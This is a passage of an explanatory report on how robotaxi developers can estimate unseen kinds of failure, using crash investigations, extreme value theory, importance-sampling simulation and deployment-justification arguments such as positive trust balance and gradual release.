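Good recording gives a warning before the first death for most kinds of failure that are rarely fatal, but if a kind of failure is fatal half the time, even perfect recording gives that warning only half the time.

The number of *kinds* found before the first death is even harder to predict, because it depends on the tail as well as on $s$. Under the power law fitted to the invented log, and with no repairs, 513 encounters would reveal about 260 kinds and 30,000 would reveal about 3,300. In Koopman's imaginary fleet with 100 kinds, the developer would almost certainly have found 99 or 100 of them by the first death. In his fleet with 100,000 kinds, 513 to 30,000 encounters would reveal about 500 to 26,000 kinds.

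Nobody can state the count for a real fleet until someone has died, and then only if the developer recorded the encounters. If the death came after 10,000 encounters, a developer that had recorded them all would report about 1,700 kinds, while one with the same cars on the same streets that had recorded only a tenth of them would report about 400.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

None of the known deaths in crashes with driverless Waymo cars appears to have begun with the software mishandling an edge case. The best-documented fatal failures happened in cars with a person behind the wheel.

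On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that the ride-hailing company Uber was using to test its own driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
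|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

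The sensors had detected her in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never calculated that she was steadily crossing the road. Its design also did not account for jaywalkers.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then waited one second before it could brake, a delay Uber had built in to prevent needless emergency stops. Even after the delay, it was designed not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and attributed several contributing causes to Uber's inadequate safety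 culture.

Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and the crash, the fleet had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving itself, none of which would have led an engineer to expect the death of a pedestrian. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two more, a passer-by vandalized it. In the remaining two, the test car hit something else. One was a collision with a bent post in a bicycle lane, and the other was with a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

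It is less clear whether Uber had found this kind of failure. NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations, including its inability to classify this pedestrian and predict her path. But Uber could have anticipated that a test system would have limitations without having recorded this one. After 50,000 trips along the route, the cars had probably already encountered people crossing away from a crosswalk, but a crash list would not include those encounters if the car missed the person or the operator took over. An engineer might also have found the problem by reading the design and asking what the software would do about a jaywalker.

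The crash also shows how much $s$ depends on things other than the edge case. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever the test system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with that braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the true benefit may have been smaller. Still, the braking could probably have made the same encounter a near miss. A developer that estimated $s$ from cars with the braking active would have badly underestimated it for cars without it.

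### Two trucks across the road

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot near Williston, Florida, hit a semitrailer truck that was turning left across the car's lanes (NTSB, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*). The car's driver died. Investigators found that Autopilot was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and could not do so, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*. The car therefore did not slow down.

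The NTSB adopted that report in September 2017. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing one person (NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020)). The truck was crossing the southbound lanes from a private road.

The two crashes are the same kind of failure when grouped by situation, because in both the car failed to stop for a truck crossing the road. They may have had different causes in the software, since the cars were different models built three years apart. A federal report had publicly described the danger before the second death, so nobody needed to discover another edge case to foresee that it could happen again. The developer needed a working repair, or a way to keep drivers from using the system on roads where trucks could cross.

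Knowing the kind of failure would not have been enough to predict when the second death would happen. That time depended on how often Teslas met crossing trucks, how often the system missed them, and how often the driver was also not watching. A change in any of these would change $s$.

### Counting minor crashes

Safety engineers have long tried to predict rare disasters from common mishaps. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If driving had a fixed ratio like this, a developer could estimate the number of fatal crashes by counting minor collisions and dividing by the ratio.

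But such a ratio describes one particular mix of causes. Suppose a fleet has 300 low-speed scrapes and one pedestrian death per 100 million miles. Engineers improve how the cars park, and the scrapes fall to 30. The old ratio now predicts one death per billion miles, but the cars are as likely as before to kill a pedestrian.

Uber's list has the same weakness. Most of the entries were other drivers hitting the test cars, and the company could have prevented many of those crashes without making a jaywalker any safer. A ratio of minor events to deaths can help predict deaths only if the minor events are milder outcomes of the same failures that cause them. This is more plausible for a car that brakes slightly too late for a stopped vehicle, where a small change in speed or distance can turn a near miss into a collision.

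### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory replaces the fixed ratio with a curve fitted to the data. Civil engineers first used it to work out the largest force or highest flood a structure must withstand when their records were too short to contain the worst case. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) applies the theory to driving, using near collisions instead of floods.

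The method needs a measure of how close a car came to crashing. One candidate is time to collision, the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or course. Another is the brake threat number, the braking a car needs to avoid a collision divided by the braking it has available. A car closing at speed $v$ on an obstacle at distance $d$ needs a deceleration of $v^2/(2d)$. At 10 metres per second and 20 metres away, it needs 2.5 m/s², so if it has 8 m/s² available, its brake threat number is 0.31. At 6.25 metres the number reaches 1, and at any shorter distance braking can no longer prevent the crash.

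At that point the time to collision is 0.6 seconds. A car closing twice as fast reaches its point of no return at 25 metres, with 1.25 seconds left. A given brake threat number therefore means roughly the same danger at different speeds, unlike a given time to collision. This may be why Åsljung got more credible results from measures of when a crash becomes unavoidable than from measures of the crash itself. Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, also found that the choice of measure strongly affects the conclusions.

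The analyst next chooses a threshold $u$, keeps only the events above it, and fits a curve called a generalized Pareto distribution to them. If the fleet has $k$ such events in $T$ miles, the estimated rate of reaching a brake threat number of 1 is

$$\frac{k}{T}\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{1-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how widely the events spread above the threshold, and $\xi$ sets the shape of the tail. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, a negative $\xi$ means the tail stops at some maximum, and when $\xi = 0$ the expression becomes $(k/T)\,e^{-(1-u)/\sigma}$.

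Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles without a crash and records 200 events above a threshold of 0.5, with $\sigma = 0.05$. The forecast depends heavily on $\xi$.

| Tail shape $\xi$ | Predicted miles per unavoidable collision |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | Never |
| −0.05 | 524 million |
| 0 | 11 million |
| 0.05 | 1.7 million |
| 0.1 | 512,000 |

With 200 events, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.07, which is too large to reliably distinguish between these rows. In a real fit, a higher $\xi$ tends to come with a lower $\sigma$, which narrows the range a little. The forecast is still very uncertain because it extrapolates from common moderate braking to something that has never happened.

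The method has nevertheless passed one test on real roads. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) used 250,000 km of human driving to estimate the rate of rear-end collisions, and the estimates were reasonable compared with crash statistics. This distance is far shorter than counting crashes would require, and the data need not include a collision.

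However, the researchers could fit the curve in two ways, with different results. When they used only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers looked significantly safer than average. The researchers attributed this to the drivers' training as test drivers, which is plausible but makes the test less demanding. Nobody can say which fit was right without knowing how safe those particular drivers were.

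Later work has moved closer to automated cars. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, used field data from Volvo cars to estimate the average time between failures, with a systematic method for choosing the threshold. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used sensor data from Waymo's cars and checked its model against observed near misses. The model predicted too many severe near misses and too few milder ones. Predicting too many severe ones errs on the side of caution, but it is still worrying because the severe end of the curve is the part that leads to collisions.

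### Failures that skip the near miss

Extreme value theory can be used to predict a fatal crash from near misses only if both lie on the same curve, which requires them to share causes. *TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018), the final report of the Swedish research project behind much of this work, describes studies that covered only rear-end collisions and cars with human drivers. A full assessment would need measures for every type of collision, and those measures would have to be comparable across situations. The researchers had also not yet established how sensor errors affect the estimates.

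Sensor and software errors are the main problem for edge cases, as the Tempe data show. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the Uber car was 243 feet away and travelling at 44.8 mph. To stop before reaching the woman's path, it would have had to decelerate at about 2.7 m/s². Dividing that by Uber's limit of 7 m/s² gives a true brake threat number of about 0.4, which is mild.

But the software did not expect her to enter the car's path, so a threat number based on its predictions would have been zero. By the time it placed her partly in the lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, the car already needed to brake at about 6.8 m/s², and the number would have jumped to almost 1. If someone had crossed a little sooner on an earlier trip and cleared the lane, the same calculation would have recorded no near miss. An analyst could have fitted an excellent curve to the car's braking behind other vehicles without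 learning anything about this danger.

A partial remedy is to calculate the threat afterwards, from what people and vehicles actually did. Åsljung proposes a retrospective version of the brake threat number for monitoring a fleet after launch. In a simulated field test, a monitor based on extreme values stopped unsafe software much sooner than one based on collisions, and the retrospective measure reduced the risk about as much as the predictive one. Such monitoring could help a developer catch a faulty update early. But the test used a simple cruise-control function and other cars cutting in, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar edge cases.

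In Tempe, the sensors tracked something in the road even while the software misjudged what it was, so a retrospective measure might have revealed earlier encounters. The measure would not have helped if the recording contained no trace of the obstacle. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for reducing test driving, found that every approach had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

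## Can simulation and deliberate search find what the road has not shown?

When an event is very rare, most of the data that a fleet collects on real roads contain little information about it, a problem Liu and Feng call the "curse of rarity." *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash in any one time step of driving between one in a billion and one in a million. At one in a billion, ten billion time steps would contain about ten crashes, and a crash rate estimated from ten crashes has a random error of about 30%.

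Rarity also slows training. Engineers adjust a network by averaging corrections computed from many examples. Corrections from routine driving roughly cancel out, but they add noise to the average. Suppose one example in a million is informative, and corrections from routine examples are about as large as those from informative ones. Liu and Feng show that dropping the routine examples then cuts the variance of the average by a factor of at least a million. But choosing which examples to keep is difficult. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing.

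A developer can use a simulator to skip routine miles and search for situations that make the car fail. This can reveal kinds of failure much faster than driving does. The developer can also estimate how often a failure would happen on the road, but only if the simulator includes the situation that causes it and the developer knows how common that situation is.

### Making danger common, then correcting for it

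A developer who fills a simulator with reckless drivers will see far more crashes than a real fleet would. Importance sampling recovers the real crash rate by giving each simulated crash a weight. If $p(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the simulator, the estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{crashes}} \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

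Suppose another driver runs a red light at one in 100,000 of the junctions a robotaxi crosses, and the robotaxi fails to avoid that driver one time in ten. The crash rate is then one per million crossings. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million crossings to produce 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%.

Suppose the developer instead puts a red-light runner in half of the simulated crossings. Each crash then gets a weight of $(1/100{,}000)/(1/2)$, or 1/50,000. In 2,000 crossings there should be about 1,000 red-light runners and 100 crashes, so the estimate is $100/(2{,}000 \times 50{,}000)$, or one crash per million crossings. The developer gets the same accuracy with one fifty-thousandth as many crossings.

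But suppose the software also mistakes people in yellow raincoats for road signs, causing two more crashes per million crossings. If the simulator contains no raincoats, the estimate stays at one per million when the true rate is three. More runs only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. An engineer who thinks of raincoats can add one by hand and discover the failure. But to weight that crash, the engineer needs $p(x)$, how often robotaxis meet people in yellow raincoats, which has to come from observations of real streets.

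Simulation can also miss failures that the simulator is able to reproduce. To choose which events to make more common, testers must predict which ones the car will handle badly, usually by using a simpler model of its software. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) warn in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the estimated crash rate may be too low if the real software has weaknesses that the simpler model lacks.

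Suddenly encountering a U-turn might always make the robotaxi crash but never the stand-in. If this happens in one crossing in a million and the simulator leaves U-turns at their natural frequency, 499 out of 500 batches of 2,000 crossings would contain none and would suggest half the true crash rate. The method is still right on average, but only because an occasional batch gives a figure about 500 times too high. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by combining several stand-ins and adjusting the mixture as test results arrive, which they tried on simulated overtaking.

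### Virtual bad drivers

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) was an early attempt to apply such methods to self-driving cars. It estimates the probability that a measure of safety, such as the time to collision, falls below a threshold in normal traffic. The paper argues that engineers cannot instead prove a car's behaviour "correct", since running a red light may be the right choice when an out-of-control truck is approaching from behind.

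Importance sampling becomes harder as the number of road users grows, because the weights multiply together and can vary enormously. Liu and Feng note that most earlier methods therefore handled only short scenes with few vehicles. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a way round this in *Nature*. They trained virtual drivers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. Their "dense" version left out of the training the long stretches in which nothing dangerous could happen.

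The researchers surrounded real cars with virtual traffic on two Michigan test tracks, one urban and one highway, according to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023). *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method speeds up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times. That figure compares two ways of testing in the same modelled traffic. The study dealt mainly with moving objects and road geometry, and other factors such as weather could come later, according to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*.

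TeraSim is an open-source simulator that builds on this work. Each hazard in it has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For instance, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a car that is at least 5 metres per second slower may hit it by failing to react. Sun and colleagues used TeraSim to test Autoware Universe, a free driving system popular with researchers, and estimated that it crashed about once every 240 miles.

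In at least one test crash that nobody had scripted, a driver cut in sharply, Autoware braked to a stop and then pulled away very slowly, and the car behind ran into it. Combining simple hazards can therefore reveal unexpected failures. For the crash-rate estimate, though, the researchers gave Autoware's planning software the true positions of everything around it, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by recognition errors, such as mistaking a child for a road sign.

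In October 2026, the same group published a fuller assessment, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It simulates danger by modelling human errors, such as a driver briefly overlooking a nearby vehicle. The researchers adjusted how often these errors occurred until the simulated crashes resembled those in police records. To choose which moments to make more dangerous, they used a model of human driving in place of the self-driving car. This works well for dangers that people and software share. But Uber's test car killed a woman who was slowly pushing a bicycle across the road, a situation that a model of an attentive human would probably rate as easy to avoid.

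*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00 in Michigan, although some agreement is expected after such tuning. Autoware crashed about once every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the simulated human drivers. It also passed only 6 of 14 tests of basic skills, and hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk.

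The tests also revealed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a problem its developers fixed after Liu and colleagues reported it. But a system that crashes every 332 miles is an easy test for a method designed to measure rare events, since even ordinary simulation would produce 100 such crashes in about 33,000 miles. The results do not show how well the method would work on a robotaxi that has very few serious crashes and whose remaining failures may be ones the simulator does not contain.

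### Searching without regard to frequency

A developer who only wants to find failures can ignore how common they are. *DeepXplore* (2017) searched for failures in neural networks by reversing the usual training procedure. It adjusted the image instead of the network, changing it step by step in whichever direction made several networks for the same task disagree. If one network would steer left and another right, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image first. The program also favoured images that activated parts of a network earlier tests had not used.

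DeepXplore found thousands of wrong behaviours in fifteen networks, only some of which were built for driving. That number counts inputs, and thousands of altered images may all expose one weakness. The method also cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share. Because the mix of test images did not match what a car's cameras would see on the road, the number of failures cannot be converted into a rate per mile.

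Newer simulators can generate whole scenes. In February, Waymo (2026) announced its World Model, an adaptation of Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Waymo claims that the model can simulate situations its fleet has never observed, with matching camera images and lidar data, because Genie learned from a huge variety of videos. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex and a snow-covered tropical street. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the layout of a recorded one, or convert ordinary dashcam footage into simulations.

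Generated sensor data, if realistic enough, would remove a major limitation of tests that give the software perfect information. Waymo also says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds. But its announcement doesn't include a count of the failures found this way or a comparison with failures on the road. The mileage alone is weak evidence that the simulation finds new failures, since many of those miles could be variations of situations the car already handles.

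One of Waymo's examples of a simulated hazard was a flooded suburban street. About two months later, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a real road and drove in anyway. The incident shows that a company can be able to simulate a type of hazard without finding every way a car can mishandle it. It does not prove that the simulator failed, because Waymo may never have simulated that combination of road, speed and water.

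Strange scenes may also be the wrong priority. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Simulating a strange scene, such as an elephant on the road, also doesn't show engineers how often cars will encounter it. If the simulator generates scenes freely, their proportions will partly reflect its training videos, which are likely to show elephants more often than cars encounter them in Phoenix.

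Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, searches its recordings instead of starting with an imagined scene. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the company's tool, Meteor, which uses AI models that interpret images and text. In the paper's example, Meteor examines a failure and proposes that the software misses pedestrians whose legs or head are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of driving for similar cases, using queries such as "torso visible, no legs". If the software does much worse on these cases than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the examples on for training. When there are too few recordings, a second tool generates more.

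Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that simply collecting more data would be far too slow. In their illustration, a network's error falls in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power $-0.1$. Cutting the error by a factor of 10,000 would then take $10^{40}$ times as much data. They propose changing what training tries to minimise. If scenario $s$ has probability $p_s$ and average error $L_s$ over many variations, the two objectives are

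$$\text{ordinary training: } \sum_s p_s L_s, \qquad \text{Mobileye's proposal: } \max_s L_s.$$

A motorcyclist lying in the road barely affects the sum, because $p_s$ is tiny. The second objective omits $p_s$, so a consistent failure on fallen motorcyclists gets attention however rare they are. That makes sense for repairs, but without $p_s$ the developer cannot work out how much safer a repair has made the car.

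Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail is "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools to point at it". They publish no list, count or frequencies to support this. Naming each kind of failure after finding it does not show how many are left. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) also says that Meteor is designed to find recurring weaknesses and not "black swan" events, which are combinations so unusual that they will hardly ever repeat. If the tail is heavy, such events could together cause a substantial share of the harm.

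Meteor also starts from examples where the software's answer was recognisably wrong, so it would miss the child in the raincoat if an automatic label contained the same error as the car's output.

### When a search stops finding anything new

Even if new kinds of failure have almost stopped appearing after a long search, a developer cannot use Good–Turing to conclude that the unseen share on the road is close to zero. The estimate requires the next encounter to come from the same source as the log, and a directed search samples situations very differently from ordinary driving.

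Suppose the invented fleet's simulator can represent only the kinds of edge case that make up 80% of the fleet's encounters on the road. A thorough search would find each of these kinds many times. The search log would then contain no singletons, so the formula would give an unseen share of zero. But if nobody has recorded the other kinds on the road, 20% of the fleet's encounters there would still be of an unseen kind. Searching for another year would make the estimate of zero look more convincing but would not reduce the true share.

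The search may stop finding new failures even sooner if it keeps repeating what has worked. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, note that searches based on reinforcement learning tend to exploit known failures too heavily and cover the range of possible failures poorly. A program rewarded for every crash may learn that cutting in closely nearly always causes one, and then produce 10,000 slightly different crashes of that kind. Their alternative tracks how much the program has learned about each part of the simulation, though they demonstrated it only in a simple grid world.

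A search rewarded for novelty can make the unseen share look too high. It may turn up many strange failures that real cars would almost never meet, each seen only once, and these would inflate the Good–Turing estimate. The method held up fairly well in Böhme's fuzzing experiments, but there it was used to predict what the same fuzzer would find next in the same program, whereas a robotaxi developer wants to predict which failures will occur on the road.

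Importance sampling avoids this problem for hazards inside the simulator, because the weights restore their real proportions. A developer can therefore report the weighted crash rate as the rate from modelled hazards. The developer should treat a flat discovery curve mainly as a sign that a different simulator or search method is needed.

### Do simulated failures happen on real roads?

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. A simulator that is easier than real driving hides failures and creates false confidence, and unrealistic flaws in a simulator cause false alarms that waste engineers' time. In some of the studies, simulated failures only partly carried over to a physical vehicle. In others, different simulators gave different results for the same driving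 system.

Most of the 235 studies tried to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, for example with more realistic camera images. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that narrowing the gap in one respect does not show that a simulated test and a real one would give the same result. Only 61 studies used more than one of four types of measure (sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes).

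*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared hundreds of tests run with the same road layouts and obstacle positions in pure simulation, in two mixtures of real and virtual testing, and entirely in the real world. Mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle and its real sensor data with virtual elements, reproduced real failures best. This is useful evidence about scenes that researchers have already chosen, but it cannot show which scenes they left out.

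Other researchers compare simulators with each other, which costs much less than road testing. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as a true defect if it occurs in all three of its simulators, and as invalid if it occurs in only one or two. This rule should remove many false alarms, but it could also discard a real failure that only one simulator is detailed enough to reproduce, such as one that depends on glare from a wet road. All three simulators may also lack the same hazard.

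No published study appears to have compared the failures a search found in simulation with those the same fleet later met in public service. A developer could do this with its own records by freezing its list of simulated failures, waiting until the fleet had recorded, say, 50 kinds of failure that were new to the road log, and counting how many were already on the list. If 30 were, the search had found about 60% of the new kinds before they occurred on the road, give or take about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence.

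The developer would have to run this check on the software as it was before any repairs, for instance by replaying the new recordings through the old version. Otherwise, failures that the developer had found in simulation and fixed would no longer appear on the road, and the search would look less useful than it was.

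## What can justify driverless service when the number is unknown?

Neither driving nor simulation can put an upper limit on how many kinds of edge case remain, yet robotaxis carry passengers every day. Any justification for the service has to work without that number. Some people point to the injuries the cars already prevent. Others rely on how a developer works, or on releasing cars in small steps. One objection is that a good average does not excuse a danger the developer knows about.

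### The cost of waiting

If a fleet hurts fewer people than human drivers would, delaying its expansion means more injuries. Waymo's figures imply about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, a six-month pause would mean about 21 more serious crashes, assuming that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person on the same streets.

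That assumption is generous. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but only 32.3 million of them with passengers. If only miles with passengers replaced human driving, and the same share applied to the whole record, human drivers would have had about 30 serious crashes instead of 58. The pause would then cause 10 or 11. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that mass transit is far safer than human driving, so robotaxis that draw people away from it could make travel more dangerous.

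The argument is still strong for serious injuries on the streets where Waymo has its record. It is much weaker for deaths, freeways, snowy cities and companies without a comparable record.

Engineers say a car has a "positive risk balance" if it causes harm at a lower rate than human drivers do. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, estimated the harm from waiting for nearly perfect cars. But according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020), the report assumed that developers know exactly how safe their cars are at launch.

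Without that knowledge, a car that is probably safer than human drivers may still be a bad bet. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a new car has half the human rate of fatal crashes and a 20% chance that it has three times the human rate. Its expected rate is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1$ times the human rate, so launching it would save no lives on average.

### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner would let a developer launch with this kind of uncertainty if its best estimate of safety is acceptable and it tests as much as is practicable, follows rigorous engineering practice, monitors the cars after release and fixes the problems it finds, and has a strong safety culture. Such a developer needs less confidence at launch but has a stricter duty to watch for problems afterwards.

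To illustrate the limits of testing, they use the example of 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens on average once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the recordings and a 90% chance of not appearing in the road tests. If there were 100 kinds of event this rare, the recordings would miss about 37 of them, and those 37 together would occur about once every 2.7 million miles in service.

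Rigorous engineering guards against errors that can make test results misleading, such as training a network on the data meant for its final safety check. Monitoring relies on safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the developer's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe. If one claim is that the cars stop for school buses, an indicator could be the share of encounters in which they did. Koopman and Wagner want developers to respond to every incident, including near misses, instead of waiting for several people to die.

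Monitoring can turn the bad bet above into a good one. Suppose the developer plans to drive a billion miles, over which human drivers would have 22 fatal crashes. Launching the whole fleet at once would also lead to 22 on average. If the developer instead drives 100 million miles first, and withdraws the cars if they have had four or more fatal crashes, the expected total falls to about 15, including the crashes human drivers would have over the remaining distance if the cars were withdrawn. Tracking near misses could give an earlier warning and save more lives, but only for failures that cause near misses before they cause fatal crashes.

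The approach also depends on repairs that work, and Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a developer can't assume they will. Koopman and Wagner say that the prospect of fixing bugs in later updates does not justify a low standard at launch.

Safety culture is the hardest part for an outsider to judge. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet while trying to pull over. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before it showed the dragging. A regulator that gets its evidence from the developer can't rely on positive trust balance if it doubts that the evidence is complete.

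### Releasing cars gradually

Developers can also start with a few cars and use those cars' safe operation to justify adding more. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this "confidence bootstrapping". According to the summary in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), they argue that the practice is inevitable because claims of safety have a real chance of being wrong. They offer a version of conservative Bayesian inference for limiting the risk while cars are being added.

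When nothing else is known about the car, the steps have to be small. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after $n$ miles without a fatal failure, the chance of at least one in the next $m$ miles is $m/(n+m)$. To keep that chance at 5%, the next step can be only $n/19$ miles, or about 5% of the distance driven so far. Fourteen such steps would roughly double the total distance, and the chance of a fatal failure during them would be about one half, the same as for doubling the distance in one step. Small steps therefore reduce the total risk only if the developer learns something between them and acts on it.

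Good evidence from before launch allows larger steps. Suppose a developer can justify a probability $\theta$ that its software will practically never cause a death. If the software is not that safe, let $x$ be its chance of getting through the first $n$ miles without a fatal failure. The chance of a fatal failure in the next $n$ miles is then at most

$$\max_{0<x<1}\ \frac{(1-\theta)\,x(1-x)}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,x}.$$

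With $\theta = 0.9$ this is 2.6%, and with $\theta = 0.5$ it is 17%. The worst case is software with a little less than an even chance of completing the first $n$ miles without a failure, because much more dangerous software would probably have failed already, and much safer software would probably complete the next stretch too.

These figures apply only if the next miles resemble the previous ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites related work on how to use evidence from before a software change to assess the changed car. Moving even ten cars from city streets to freeways is a large step compared with adding ten cars to a route the fleet already drives, because freeways have their own kinds of edge case.

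### When the average hides a hazard

Koopman and Widen argue that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough. A fleet could have 80% fewer injuries than human drivers over 95% of its miles, but twice as many over the other 5%, perhaps all in one neighbourhood. It would still have 71% fewer injuries overall, but people in that neighbourhood would be at greater risk than with human drivers.

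Koopman and Widen's real example is the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district of San Francisco. Of 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with the city's fire department, 11 happened in or near it. They note that the district also has some of the most emergency calls in the country, so the count does not show that the cars drove worse there. Nobody can separate bad driving from greater exposure without the number of robotaxi miles and emergency calls in each district, but the delays affect the people who live there in either case.

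The objection is most convincing when the developer already knows about the danger. A company can usually keep its robotaxis running while it repairs a fault or avoids the situations that trigger it, so deciding whether to repair the fault isn't a choice between robotaxis and human drivers. NHTSA has not traditionally excused a defect because a vehicle was safe overall. One recall covered a driving system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

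Some other industries require more than a favourable comparison. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) lists several alternative tests, including one that requires a company to keep risk as low as is reasonably practicable. Under that test, a robotaxi company whose cars were already much safer than human drivers would still have to fix a fault if the repair was cheap.

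The average matters again if the only way to remove a hazard is to shut down a service that prevents many injuries. It also matters for kinds of hazard not yet seen, because nobody can repair or avoid a hazard they haven't identified.

### Slow down and ask for help

A car can have some protection against kinds of edge case that nobody has listed. It has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, slow down or stop, and ask a person for help.

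A car can detect unfamiliar situations by measuring how far a new camera image is from the nearest training examples and raising an alarm above some threshold. This might catch a frozen road but miss the hand-held stop sign, because everything in the stop-sign scene is familiar. Lowering the threshold catches more such cases but produces more false alarms. If a fleet meets an edge case every 10,000 miles and its detector gives a false alarm every 1,000 miles, people would receive at least ten needless requests for each useful one. At 4 million miles a week, that is about 4,000 needless requests.

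Koopman considers remote assistance essential for robotaxis outside very restricted conditions, and gives four conditions for it to work:

1. The car has to know when to ask. Machine learning tends to be overconfident about edge cases, so a car that mistakes a child in a yellow raincoat for a road sign may see no reason to ask.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation, which may mean reviewing what happened before the request. A live picture may not show whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit by the car.
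3. The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem.
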